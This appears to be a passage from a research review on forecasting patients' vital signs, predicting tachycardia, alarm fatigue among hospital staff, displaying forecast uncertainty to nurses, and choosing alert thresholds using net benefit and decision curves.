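The patient has about a 40% chance of scoring higher than the point forecast. If the other measurements are certain to contribute three points, the forecast score is 4, just below the urgent review threshold of 5, and the chance of reaching that threshold is about 40%.

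Uncertainty in several signs can add up. Suppose the same patient also has a forecast systolic pressure of 103 mmHg with a standard deviation of 8, and the remaining signs contribute two points. The point forecasts again give a total of 4. But if the errors in heart rate and blood pressure are independent, there is a 55% chance that the total will be 5 or more, which calls for urgent review.

Heart rate and blood pressure aren't independent, because a bleeding patient's pulse may rise while their blood pressure falls. If the two always worsened together, the chance of reaching a score of 5 would be 40% instead of 55%, but the chance of reaching 7, the level for an emergency assessment, would rise from 3% to 6%. Separate intervals for each sign can't distinguish these cases. The system needs a model that simulates all the signs together, so that it can compute the score for each simulated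 future.

In *Vital Signs Prediction and Early Warning Score Calculation Based on Continuous Monitoring*, Youssef Ali Amer, Wouters and colleagues (2020) tested the simpler approach with point forecasts. They put wearable monitors on patients in three Belgian and Dutch hospitals and analysed data from 73 cardiology patients, seven surgical patients and five dialysis patients. Every ten minutes, their model used the previous 70 minutes of data to forecast the hourly minimum, mean and maximum of each vital sign. It forecast each of the next three hours for cardiology and surgical patients, but only the next hour for dialysis patients. To make a forecast, it found the most similar past cases, usually 25, and fitted a small regression model to those cases alone.

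They then converted the forecasts and the later measurements into points, using one hospital's scoring bands. In cardiology patients, the forecast points matched the measured points 80% of the time for heart rate and oxygen saturation, and 88% of the time for breathing rate. Most of the other forecasts were off by one point. The points matched 87% to 90% of the time in surgical patients and 83% to 94% of the time in dialysis patients.

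These figures are less impressive than they look because more than 80% of the measured values scored zero points, so a system that predicted zero for everyone would have matched more than 80% of the time. Carrying the last hour's average forward did only somewhat worse than the model in cardiology and surgical patients, but much worse in dialysis patients, whose vital signs change faster. A better test would count how often the model correctly forecast a rise in points.

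The model was also least accurate for the values that matter most for alerts. In cardiology patients, the model forecast the hourly minimum and maximum less accurately than the mean, and the maximum heart rate had the largest absolute error. In dialysis patients, the lowest heart rates and systolic pressures were harder to forecast than the highest values.

The test was also probably too easy. For each forecast, Youssef Ali Amer and colleagues left only the case they were testing out of the training data. Consecutive cases were ten minutes apart and each covered an hour, so the training data could include a case from the same patient with 50 minutes of the same future readings. Accuracy would probably be lower in new patients.

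The blood pressure readings may also be unreliable, because the wearable device estimated them without a cuff, from the time a pulse takes to travel through the body. The American Heart Association advises against relying on cuffless devices for accurate blood pressure until they become more precise and reliable. Youssef Ali Amer and colleagues attribute their three-point errors in the systolic pressure score to noise, because the score jumped between 0 and 3 in hour-long windows that overlapped by 50 minutes. A system that could recognise such a jump should request a new reading instead of raising an alert.

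Jehangir and Li (2025) had a similar aim in *Enhancing Early Warning Systems*. They forecast six vital signs in MIMIC-III patients, and their best network had a mean squared error of 0.0022. An average error can't show how often the forecasts would put patients in the right scoring band, particularly if most readings are normal.

### Predicting tachycardia in intensive care

Another approach is to predict an event directly, without first forecasting the heart rate. Yoon, Mu and colleagues (2019) did this with MIMIC-II records in *Predicting tachycardia as a surrogate for instability in the intensive care unit*. They defined a tachycardia episode as at least five minutes in which at least 10% of readings were 130 beats a minute or more. This excludes isolated high readings, which would count as crossings under a simple limit.

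The researchers chose a heart rate of 130 partly because NEWS2's predecessor gave its maximum score there, and then checked whether it was linked to harm. Among 235 patients with tachycardia, 49% developed hypotension within 24 hours of their first episode, compared with 7% of 2,572 patients without tachycardia. Patients whose heart rate reached 130 also spent longer in intensive care than those who stayed below 110 (7.9 days against 5.9), and more of them needed the vasopressor norepinephrine (38% against 22%). A fast heart rate may be a sign of the underlying illness rather than a cause of these outcomes, but it still gives staff a reason to examine the patient, which is enough to justify an alert.

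The link with death is less clear. *Intelligent Clinical Decision Support* (2022), a later review of the same line of work, describes a clear increase in mortality above 130 beats a minute, but the trend in mortality in the 2019 study was not statistically significant.

Yoon and colleagues computed 42 features from each 30-minute window of vital signs, including averages, trends and measures of irregularity. They used these features to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The test compared 787 episodes of tachycardia with 707 periods from patients who never had it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.92 immediately before an episode and 0.84 half an hour before. Heart-rate features were the most useful in shorter forecasts, while breathing rate and oxygen saturation became more useful in longer ones.

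Yoon and colleagues also made a harder comparison, between each patient's risk score and the same patient's earlier baseline. The average score began to rise about 75 minutes before the first episode. They caution that this is not a reliable warning time for an individual, because patients vary around the average.

The paper describes the score as the probability of tachycardia in the next minute, but a hospital shouldn't use it that way without recalibration. Just over half of the test periods came before an episode, whereas most periods in a real unit don't. The average score just before an episode was 0.78. If that score were calibrated for an equal mix, and only 2% of periods in a real unit came before an episode, it would correspond to a probability of about 7%. An alert threshold of 50% on the uncorrected score would therefore produce many more false alerts than staff might expect.

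*Prediction of episode of hemodynamic instability using an electrocardiogram based analytic* evaluates software that uses heart-rhythm signals to predict a heart rate above 100 with low blood pressure. In 672 patients with continuous pressure monitoring, its sensitivity was about 90%, but only 34% of its high-risk warnings were correct. Yoon and colleagues didn't test their model at another hospital, and their data came from patients treated between 2001 and 2007.

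### Whether a high blood pressure alert calls for action

A well-calibrated tachycardia alert can be useful because tachycardia often comes before hypotension. The case for a high blood pressure alert is weaker. Patient A's pressure will almost certainly exceed 160 mmHg, but that doesn't mean lowering it would help.

High blood pressure readings without symptoms are common. According to NEJM Journal Watch, more than 2,000 patients at one centre in San Francisco had at least one symptomless reading above 160/90 mmHg during a ten-month study. An accurate forecasting system with a limit of 160 mmHg could therefore raise many correct alerts that require no treatment.

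In its 2024 statement on this group of patients, the American Heart Association calls symptomless blood pressure "markedly elevated" from 180/110 mmHg and "elevated" above 130/80, according to the American College of Cardiology. A forecast of 168 is in the lower category. The association suggests considering treatment if the pressure stays above 180/110 and the patient also had high readings before admission. For most others, it recommends repeating the measurement properly and treating underlying causes such as pain. It also warns that aggressive treatment may do more harm than good in patients without organ damage (University of Utah Health, 2024).

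That warning rests on observational studies. The largest that the American College of Cardiology describes followed 66,140 older patients in the US veterans' health system, of whom 14,084 received intensive treatment in their first 48 hours. The intensively treated patients had 28% higher odds than the others of a combined outcome that included death, stroke, kidney injury and transfer to intensive care.

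*Treatment of Hypertension Among Non-Cardiac Hospitalized Patients* reviews a study of almost 23,000 adults. Among treated patients, 10.3% went on to have kidney injury and 1.2% heart-muscle injury, compared with 7.9% and 0.6% of untreated patients. Treated patients did no better than untreated patients in any band of systolic pressure, including 160 to 199 mmHg, which contains the forecasts for A and B.

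Kushnir and colleagues pooled four studies with 77,448 patients, probably including the study of almost 23,000 patients. Each study matched patients whose doctors had intensified treatment with similar patients whose doctors had not. Intensified treatment was associated with 3.8 times the odds of stroke, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 10.3. The odds of kidney injury were 23% higher, with an interval from 13% to 33%. Without the study of drug changes made at discharge, intensified treatment was associated with 2.9 times the odds of stroke, and also with higher odds of a heart attack.

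None of these studies was a randomised trial, so they can't prove that the drugs caused the harm. Doctors may have treated the sickest patients more intensively, and matching can only account for recorded differences between patients. Still, the studies don't support quickly lowering high blood pressure that causes no symptoms, and their results are consistent enough to justify caution.

An alert could make such treatment more likely. Kushnir and colleagues list nursing alarms and vital-sign thresholds among the triggers for as-needed drugs. They also cite a survey of 181 doctors in training, in which 44% said they would start or change treatment for a systolic pressure of 140 to 159 mmHg. A system that warned of such pressures an hour early might lead these doctors to treat patients whose pressure would have fallen anyway. In principle, a good forecast could also make treatment less likely,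 by showing that a high pressure will probably fall without it.

The 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure gives stronger advice than the 2024 statement, and its recommendations show how much the right action depends on the patient:

| Patient | Blood pressure (mmHg) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital for a non-cardiac condition, without acute organ damage | Above 180/120 | Do not give intermittent extra drugs to lower it quickly |
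| Pregnant | Systolic 160 or more, or diastolic 110 or more, confirmed within 15 minutes | Give drugs to bring it below 160/110 within 30 to 60 minutes |
| Spontaneous bleeding in the brain | Systolic 150–220 on arrival | Lowering it immediately to 130–139 can be beneficial |
| After successful removal of a clot from a large brain artery | Any | Do not lower systolic pressure below 140 in the first 24 to 72 hours |

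The guideline puts the first recommendation in its "harm" category. A pregnant patient with a forecast of 168 mmHg may need urgent treatment, while a patient with the same forecast who is recovering from pneumonia and has no symptoms may need only another reading. *Management of hypertensive crisis* (2022), a British and Irish position paper, also advises doctors to "treat the patient and not the numbers" and rejects a single cut-off.

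A hospital should therefore decide which patients need a high-pressure alert, and what staff should do about it, before it chooses an exceedance probability. For a pregnant patient with a forecast of 168, the alert could tell the nurse to have a cuff and medication ready. The guideline bases treatment on a measured pressure that a second reading confirms, so even a 99.6% exceedance probability would justify preparing the drug but not giving it.

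## How staff respond to false alarms and to displayed uncertainty

Staff who receive alerts from forecasts already hear monitor alarms throughout their shift. How they respond to an alert may depend on how many earlier alarms were false and on whether the alert shows how reliable it is. None of the vital-sign forecasting studies described so far showed its prediction intervals to nurses or doctors, so the case for displaying intervals has to start from research on ordinary alarms.

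### Counting alarms

Researchers usually measure alarm load in alarms per bed per day. The best-known figure comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), a study of every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 381,560 were audible and the rest were text on a screen. The audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

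That figure is based only on occupied beds, which averaged 66 a day. Dividing by all 77 beds would give 160, and including the silent messages would give about 1,250 per occupied bed. Two hospitals with identical monitors could therefore report very different alarm loads if they counted differently.

More recent counts are also high. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary intensive care units in Berlin and 151 in two units set up for the pandemic. The logs, from the winter of 2020–21, left out ventilator alarms, so staff heard more alarms than were counted. These counts are lower than those from 2013, but the hospitals used different monitors and settings, so the difference doesn't show that alarm load has fallen.

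Alarms are also frequent in emergency departments and newborn units. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish departments over two months. About 86% were technical alarms, which report a fault such as a loose electrode. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 clinical alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so many probably ended before a nurse could have reached the cot.

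Averages also hide individual patients who set off alarms almost constantly. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a lasting irregular heart rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the unit's limit of 130. The monitor raised about 211 alarms an hour for six days. A perfect forecast with the same limit would not have helped, because the heart rate was above 130 much of the time. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150.

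Studies of predictive models may count alarms differently. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) divides each stay into eight-hour blocks and counts one alarm for any block in which the risk score reaches the threshold. A patient can therefore have only about three alarms a day, so such counts aren't comparable with the 187 from San Francisco.

### False alarms and correct alarms that need no action

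A monitor alarm is false if it misreports the patient's condition, for example because movement has disturbed the signal. A correct alarm may still need no response. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites an international standard that defines an alarm as actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration.

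In a study by Drew and colleagues, four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms against the stored signals and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recordings, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm.

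Many of the correct alarms needed no treatment either. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more. Under the guideline Drew and colleagues used, shorter episodes don't warrant drugs to correct the rhythm.

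Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured both properties in a children's hospital. They filmed 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done so. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct and the share that were actionable:

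| Vital sign | Intensive care, correct | Intensive care, actionable | Ward, correct | Ward, actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Blood pressure | 83.8% | 5.8% | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| Breathing rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| Oxygen saturation | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| All clinical alarms | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

The ward figures for blood pressure come from only 11 alarms, but those for heart rate come from 266. None of the heart-rate alarms needed action, although most reflected the true heart rate. A forecasting system that used the same limits could predict nearly every crossing and still almost never help a patient. Changing the limits or the choice of patients might help, but better prediction intervals wouldn't.

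Published rates often mix false alarms with non-actionable ones. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) gives 74% to 99% as the rate of false positive alerts in its abstract, but as the share of alarms that are non-actionable in its introduction. The two rates can differ greatly. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 24% of clinical alarms were incorrect but 87% were non-actionable.

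The definition of "actionable" also varies. Klopfenstein and colleagues report that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, but they don't count examining the patient as an intervention. A hospital that wants forecast alerts to prompt an early examination would need a broader definition, or it would score many useful alerts as failures.

### Whether frequent alarms slow the response

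Bonafide and colleagues timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They used 647 alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They then grouped these by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times from their statistical model, in minutes:

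| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

In both units, the two higher groups had significantly longer response times than the lowest group. The difference between the two higher groups could be due to chance.

In the raw ward data, the median response time was 8.3 minutes in the highest group, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the lowest. But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 58 minutes in the highest group, compared with 18 in the lowest. Nurses seem to have answered many alarms as promptly as usual and left others much longer. That could mean they were choosing between alarms, although the highest group had only 58 alarms.

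The study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for how ill the patient was or how busy the nurse was, and either could affect both the number of alarms and the response time. A slow response may also be reasonable, because if a patient's last 80 alarms needed no action, the next one probably doesn't either. The nurses had little else to judge by, since the message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

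A larger study by the same group covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video on one unit. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to *Study*, a news report from Becker's Hospital Review. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, gives an average response time of seven minutes for all alarms but less than one minute for actionable ones, and suggests that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important.

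That conclusion rests on 50 alarms at most, and the monitor may have helped the nurses, since they responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They also responded faster when they had only one patient or when no family member was at the bedside, and a little more slowly with each hour of the shift. Researchers comparing two alert systems would need to balance these influences, or they could mistake a difference in staffing for an effect of the display.

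Johansson and colleagues found a much weaker relation in the Swedish emergency departments. For severe alarms, an increase of 128 alarms an hour was associated with a one-second increase in the median time to confirm an alarm on the monitor. For less severe alarms, the same one-second increase was associated with only 4.8 more alarms an hour. At that rate, 48 more alarms an hour would add ten seconds to a median of 132 seconds. Busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms, so this study can't isolate the effect of alarms either. It also measured when staff confirmed the alarm, which isn't necessarily when they examined the patient.

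Staff themselves report a larger effect. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians in São Paulo said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies. In one of them, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and the review included studies regardless of their quality.

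Stronger evidence of cause comes from psychology experiments outside hospitals, cited by Bonafide and colleagues. In these experiments, people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly. Overall, unhelpful alarms probably slow the response to later ones, but the size of the effect in hospitals is uncertain. Klopfenstein and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether removing non-actionable alarms would reduce alarm fatigue.

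### Whether stronger alerts are more useful

Staff have a reason to answer a system's stronger alerts first if those alerts are more often useful. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested whether they are, using alerts about treatment decisions. The software learned from the records of heart-surgery patients which drugs and laboratory tests doctors usually order for a patient in a given condition. It raised an alert when an order, or the lack of one, was improbable for that patient, and it gave higher scores to alerts about more improbable decisions.

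Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 of these alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three said so. The share judged useful rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. The score was still a modest guide to individual alerts. Its ability to rank useful alerts above the rest was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Part of the rise came from the kind of alert. Missing laboratory tests made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts but only 31 of the other 123, and doctors found these alerts more useful than those about drugs. Within each kind, the strongest alerts still did better:

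| Kind of alert | Judged useful, strongest alerts | Judged useful, other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 51 of 70 (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| Missing drug | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |

If the other alerts had contained the same mix as the strongest ones, about 49% would have been useful instead of 45%, so the mix explains only about 5 points of the 22-point gap. But there are too few of the strongest drug alerts to show a reliable difference on their own.

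Two doctors agreed on whether an alert was useful for 59% to 80% of alerts, depending on the pair. They were reading old records at a computer, without the interruptions of a ward. The study supports ranking alerts by strength, but it doesn't show whether displaying the strength would change what doctors do.

A strong statistical signal can still be wrong. In one of the errors, the software recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in a patient two days after heart surgery. Most such patients should receive it, but this one was going back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding. This was recorded only in the written notes, which the software didn't read. A forecast with a narrow interval can also be wrong if the model lacks an important fact about the patient.

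Emergency staff respond differently to alarms of different severity. In Johansson and colleagues' data, the median confirmation time was 11 seconds for the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds for the less severe ones, which had a different sound. Part of this gap arises because less severe alarms stop by themselves if the vital sign returns to normal. The severity grades describe how abnormal a reading is. A forecast alert also involves the probability that the reading will occur at all, and staff used to severity grades could easily confuse the two.

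### What a displayed probability could change

Nurses already judge how reliable an alarm is from the patient's condition and the outcomes of earlier alarms. A calibrated exceedance probability would add evidence that could vary between alerts for the same patient. It would be most useful where nurses' experience is a poor guide, such as with a newly admitted patient.

A displayed probability could also lead staff to ignore alerts that they should answer. Bonafide and colleagues cite an experiment on probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Suppose there are 100 alerts, each with a 30% chance that the patient will cross the limit. A nurse who answers 30 of them at random will find only about 9 of the 30 patients who cross it. Answering all 100 would find all 30, but would also mean 70 visits to patients who don't cross it. If a crossing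 is dangerous and a visit is quick, the nurse should answer every alert, even though most are false.

A test of a display that shows prediction intervals should count responses to correct and incorrect forecasts separately. If the display makes nurses skip every uncertain alert, they will make fewer unnecessary visits and may reach the remaining patients faster. The average response time could then improve even if patients with correct but uncertain alerts came to harm. The test should also compare the interval with a point forecast alone, because any forecast might change how nurses respond.

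Telling staff that the model can't judge an unfamiliar case can also cause problems. Monitors already display similar messages. In Drew and colleagues' study, they showed the word "Artifact" when the heart signal was too noisy. This happened 538,277 times in the month, or about 260 times per occupied bed per day. If the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms and sounded a warning. A forecasting system that often reported unfamiliar cases could add many more such messages, and staff might stop reading them. Staff who did read one might think the patient was fine, so the message should state what to do next.

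### Fans, percentages and confidence tiers

A fan chart extends the recent readings with a forecast line and shades one or more intervals around it, which usually widen with time. A percentage gives the exceedance probability for one limit and one period. A confidence tier reduces that probability to a word or colour. The table shows how each format would present patients A and B from the earlier example, who both have a forecast systolic pressure of 168 mmHg in one hour. It assumes that the hospital uses "high" for probabilities of 90% or more and "medium" for those from 50% to 90%:

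| Display | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, inner 50% band | 166–170 mmHg | 158–178 mmHg |
| Fan, outer 95% band | 162–174 mmHg | 139–197 mmHg |
| Chance of exceeding 160 mmHg | 99.6% | 70% |
| Confidence tier | High | Medium |

The fan contains the most information. It shows whether the pressure is forecast to rise or fall, when it may reach the limit and how far past the limit it could go. But the nurse has to estimate by eye how likely the pressure is to cross the limit, which is hard on a small phone screen. The nurse may also expect the pressure to follow the smooth central line, although real readings will move up and down around it.

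A percentage gives the chance of a crossing directly, but only if the display also names the limit and the time. Without them, a nurse could read "70%" as the share of the next hour the patient will spend above 160 mmHg, or as a score for how ill the patient is. "In 70 of 100 cases like this, systolic pressure is above 160 mmHg one hour later" is longer but harder to misread. Neither wording shows how far the pressure might rise, so a second percentage for 180 mmHg would help.

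A tier is the quickest to read and suits a phone alert, but it loses the most information. With these cut-offs, probabilities of 51% and 89% fall in the same tier, while 89% and 91% fall in different ones. The word "high" can also be read as meaning greater danger. Patient A has the high-confidence alert, but B is far more likely to reach a pressure above 180. A label such as "crossing very likely" avoids some of this confusion.

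These comparisons are based only on what each format contains, so they don't show which one nurses would use best. A reasonable design to test would put the probability and the limit in the alert, and the fan in the patient's chart.

### How staff could misread an interval

Staff can easily mistake the "95%" beside an interval for the chance that the warning is correct, which is only 70% for patient B.

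Staff could also assume that every value in the interval is equally likely, especially if the display shows it as a plain bar. For patient B, that would put the chance of a pressure above 180 mmHg at 29%, when it is 21% if the errors follow a bell curve. It would also put the chance of a pressure within 10 mmHg of the forecast at 34% instead of 50%. Darker shading near the forecast line could show that values there are more likely. Staff could also make the opposite mistake and treat the ends of the interval as hard limits, although about one reading in 40 will be above B's upper end of 197 mmHg.

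A wide interval may look reassuring because it includes normal values. Patient B's interval starts at 139 mmHg, so a nurse might conclude that the pressure could well turn out normal. But the chance that it will be below 140 is only about 3%, and the chance that it will be above 180 is seven times as high. Other staff might mistake a wide interval for a sign of danger, when it may be wide only because the model was trained on few similar patients.

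A narrow interval can also mislead by making an unimportant forecast look urgent. An alert for patient A could give the reason for the limit, such as a recent artery operation, to help the nurse judge whether crossing it matters.

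## Setting the alert threshold

Even an alert threshold that looks strict can produce mostly false alerts, because most forecasts aren't followed by a crossing and the software makes many forecasts a day for every patient.

### Rare events and frequent forecasts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, and the patient's blood pressure crosses the clinical limit after 20 of them. The alerts have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, where specificity is the share of forecasts without a crossing that raise no alert. The system raises correct alerts for 16 of the 20 crossings and false alerts for 5% of the other 980 forecasts, which is 49. Only 16 of the 65 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is about 25%.

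This value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of forecasts that the event follows. The table keeps the sensitivity and specificity the same and changes only the base rate:

| Events per 1,000 forecasts | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |

A system that works well in intensive care could be nearly useless on a ward where crossings are much rarer, even if the model is equally good in both places. With 20 events per 1,000 forecasts and a sensitivity of 80%, the system would need a specificity of 98.4% for half of its alerts to be correct.

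More frequent forecasts produce more false alerts. A 20-bed ward that forecasts each patient's vital signs every 15 minutes makes 1,920 forecasts a day. If 1% of them raise a false alert, staff get about 19 false alerts a day, or one every 75 minutes. With forecasts every five minutes, the same 1% gives about 58 a day. A hospital therefore can't estimate its alert load from a specificity of 99% unless it also knows how often the model runs.

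### What a threshold implies about costs

A hospital can derive the threshold from what it thinks the alerts are worth. Let p be the exceedance probability, B the benefit of a true alert and C the cost of a false one, in the same units. B is how much better off the patient is than if the event had come without warning, so it is also what the patient loses when the system misses an event. An alert brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worth raising when pB is larger than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the rule is to alert when

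p > C / (B + C)

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. The formula also gives the ratio of B to C for a given threshold. In *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026), a threshold of p means that one miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p false positives.

Under the earlier rule, the ward alerts only when the whole 95% interval lies above 160 mmHg, which is in effect a threshold of 97.5%. C is then 0.975/0.025 = 39 times B, so the ward is treating a false alert as 39 times as bad as a miss. That is hard to defend if a false alert leads to a short visit and a miss could harm the patient. If the ward uses the point-forecast rule, the threshold is 50% and it is treating the two errors as equally bad.

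The threshold only makes sense for an event that matters. A 10% threshold would flag all three patients from the earlier example (A, B and C) if the clinical limit were 160 mmHg, but only B if it were 180 mmHg. If the ward has no reason to act on a pressure of 165 mmHg, the higher limit is better.

Few hospitals could put a number on B or C directly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest the more natural question of how many biopsies a doctor would do to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten has a threshold of 10%. A charge nurse could similarly say how many visits are worth making to find one patient whose pressure is about to fall.

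The threshold should depend on what staff can do when they arrive. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. If staff can do nothing useful with a warning, B is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100%, so no alert is worth sending. This may be true of many symptomless patients with a forecast of 168 mmHg.

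The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would not change how patients rank, but a patient with a 40% risk would appear to have a 4% risk. With a 10% threshold, that patient would get no alert.

The formula also treats C as constant, which it probably isn't. If unhelpful alarms slow the response to later ones, the twentieth false alert of a shift does more harm than the first.

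### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures a whole set of alerts using the same trade-off. For n forecasts and a threshold t, it is

correct alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. The system with 16 correct and 49 false alerts per 1,000 forecasts has a net benefit of 0.016 − 0.049/9, or about 0.0106. A system that raised 10.6 correct alerts per 1,000 forecasts and no false ones would have the same net benefit.

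The comparison should include two simple policies, which are to alert for every forecast and to send no alerts at all. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 forecasts, keeping the system's 16 correct and 49 false alerts fixed:

| Threshold | False alerts that equal one miss | The system | Alert every time | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 15.5 | 10.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 10.6 | −88.9 | 0 |
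| 20% | 4 | 3.8 | −225 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −5.0 | −400 | 0 |

A hospital should use this system if it would accept nine false alerts to avoid one miss, but not if it would accept only two. These preferences correspond to thresholds of 10% and 33%, and the system's net benefit reaches zero at 24.6%, which is also its positive predictive value. In general, a set of alerts is better than no alerts only if its positive predictive value is higher than the hospital's threshold.

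A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. When a model outputs probabilities, the alerts change along the curve because a higher threshold flags fewer patients. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of men who might need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. The prediction model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is slightly better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

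Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they think no reasonable patient or doctor would demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. A hospital should likewise agree on a plausible range of thresholds before it looks at the results. Otherwise a supplier could point to a large benefit at a threshold nobody on the ward would choose.

Poor calibration lowers net benefit even if the model ranks patients well. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of machine learning in heart surgery, makes this point and adds that few studies in the field report decision curves. When forecasts repeat every few minutes, four successive alerts may warn of the same crossing. Counting them as four correct alerts exaggerates the benefit, since the patient gains from only one. A hospital should count each crossing once and count every false alert that interrupts someone.

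### Stopping repeated alerts

If forecasts are made every 15 minutes, a patient whose exceedance probability stays above the threshold for two hours would set off eight alerts. The simplest remedy is a silencing period, during which the same patient can't trigger another alert. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues used a 30-minute silencing period in *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* (2020).

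Their system, developed on records from a Swiss intensive care unit, scores each patient's risk of circulatory failure every five minutes. They define circulatory failure as raised blood lactate together with either a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or less or treatment with drugs that support the circulation. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. The system predicted 90% of circulatory failure events, 82% of them more than two hours ahead, and raised 0.05 alarms per patient per hour, or one alarm an hour for 20 patients.

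In the preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), Hyland, Faltys and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of events, and about 30% of the alarms were then correct. Only 3.1% of the five-minute time points fell within the eight hours before an event, so the alarms were far better than chance. By the rule above, the alarms are worth having if missing an event is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

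A single threshold did not suit every patient. Among neurosurgical patients, only 8.1% of alarms were correct. Hyland and colleagues suggest that doctors often keep blood pressure high in these patients, who may also have raised lactate because of a local problem in the brain. If a hospital considers alarms worthwhile only when at least 10% are correct, it would do better to send none for this group than to send these.

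A patient may get worse while alerts are silenced, and the risk grows with the length of the silence. Hyland and colleagues dealt with one such case by ending the silence early if the patient went into circulatory failure and recovered, so that the system could warn of a second episode. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation reported in April 2026 that its deterioration alerts, which use fresh data every 20 minutes, now stay silent for six hours after each page, up from four. A patient who worsens an hour after a page can't trigger another for five hours. One solution would be to let a large rise in risk end the silence early.

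Silencing also changes the positive predictive value, even though the model stays the same. Suppose one deteriorating patient sets off 12 alerts in an hour, and 12 stable patients set off one false alert each. The positive predictive value is 12 in 24, or 50%. With a silencing period of an hour, the deteriorating patient sets off only one alert, and the positive predictive value falls to 1 in 13, or 8%. Two systems are therefore comparable only if they use the same silencing period.

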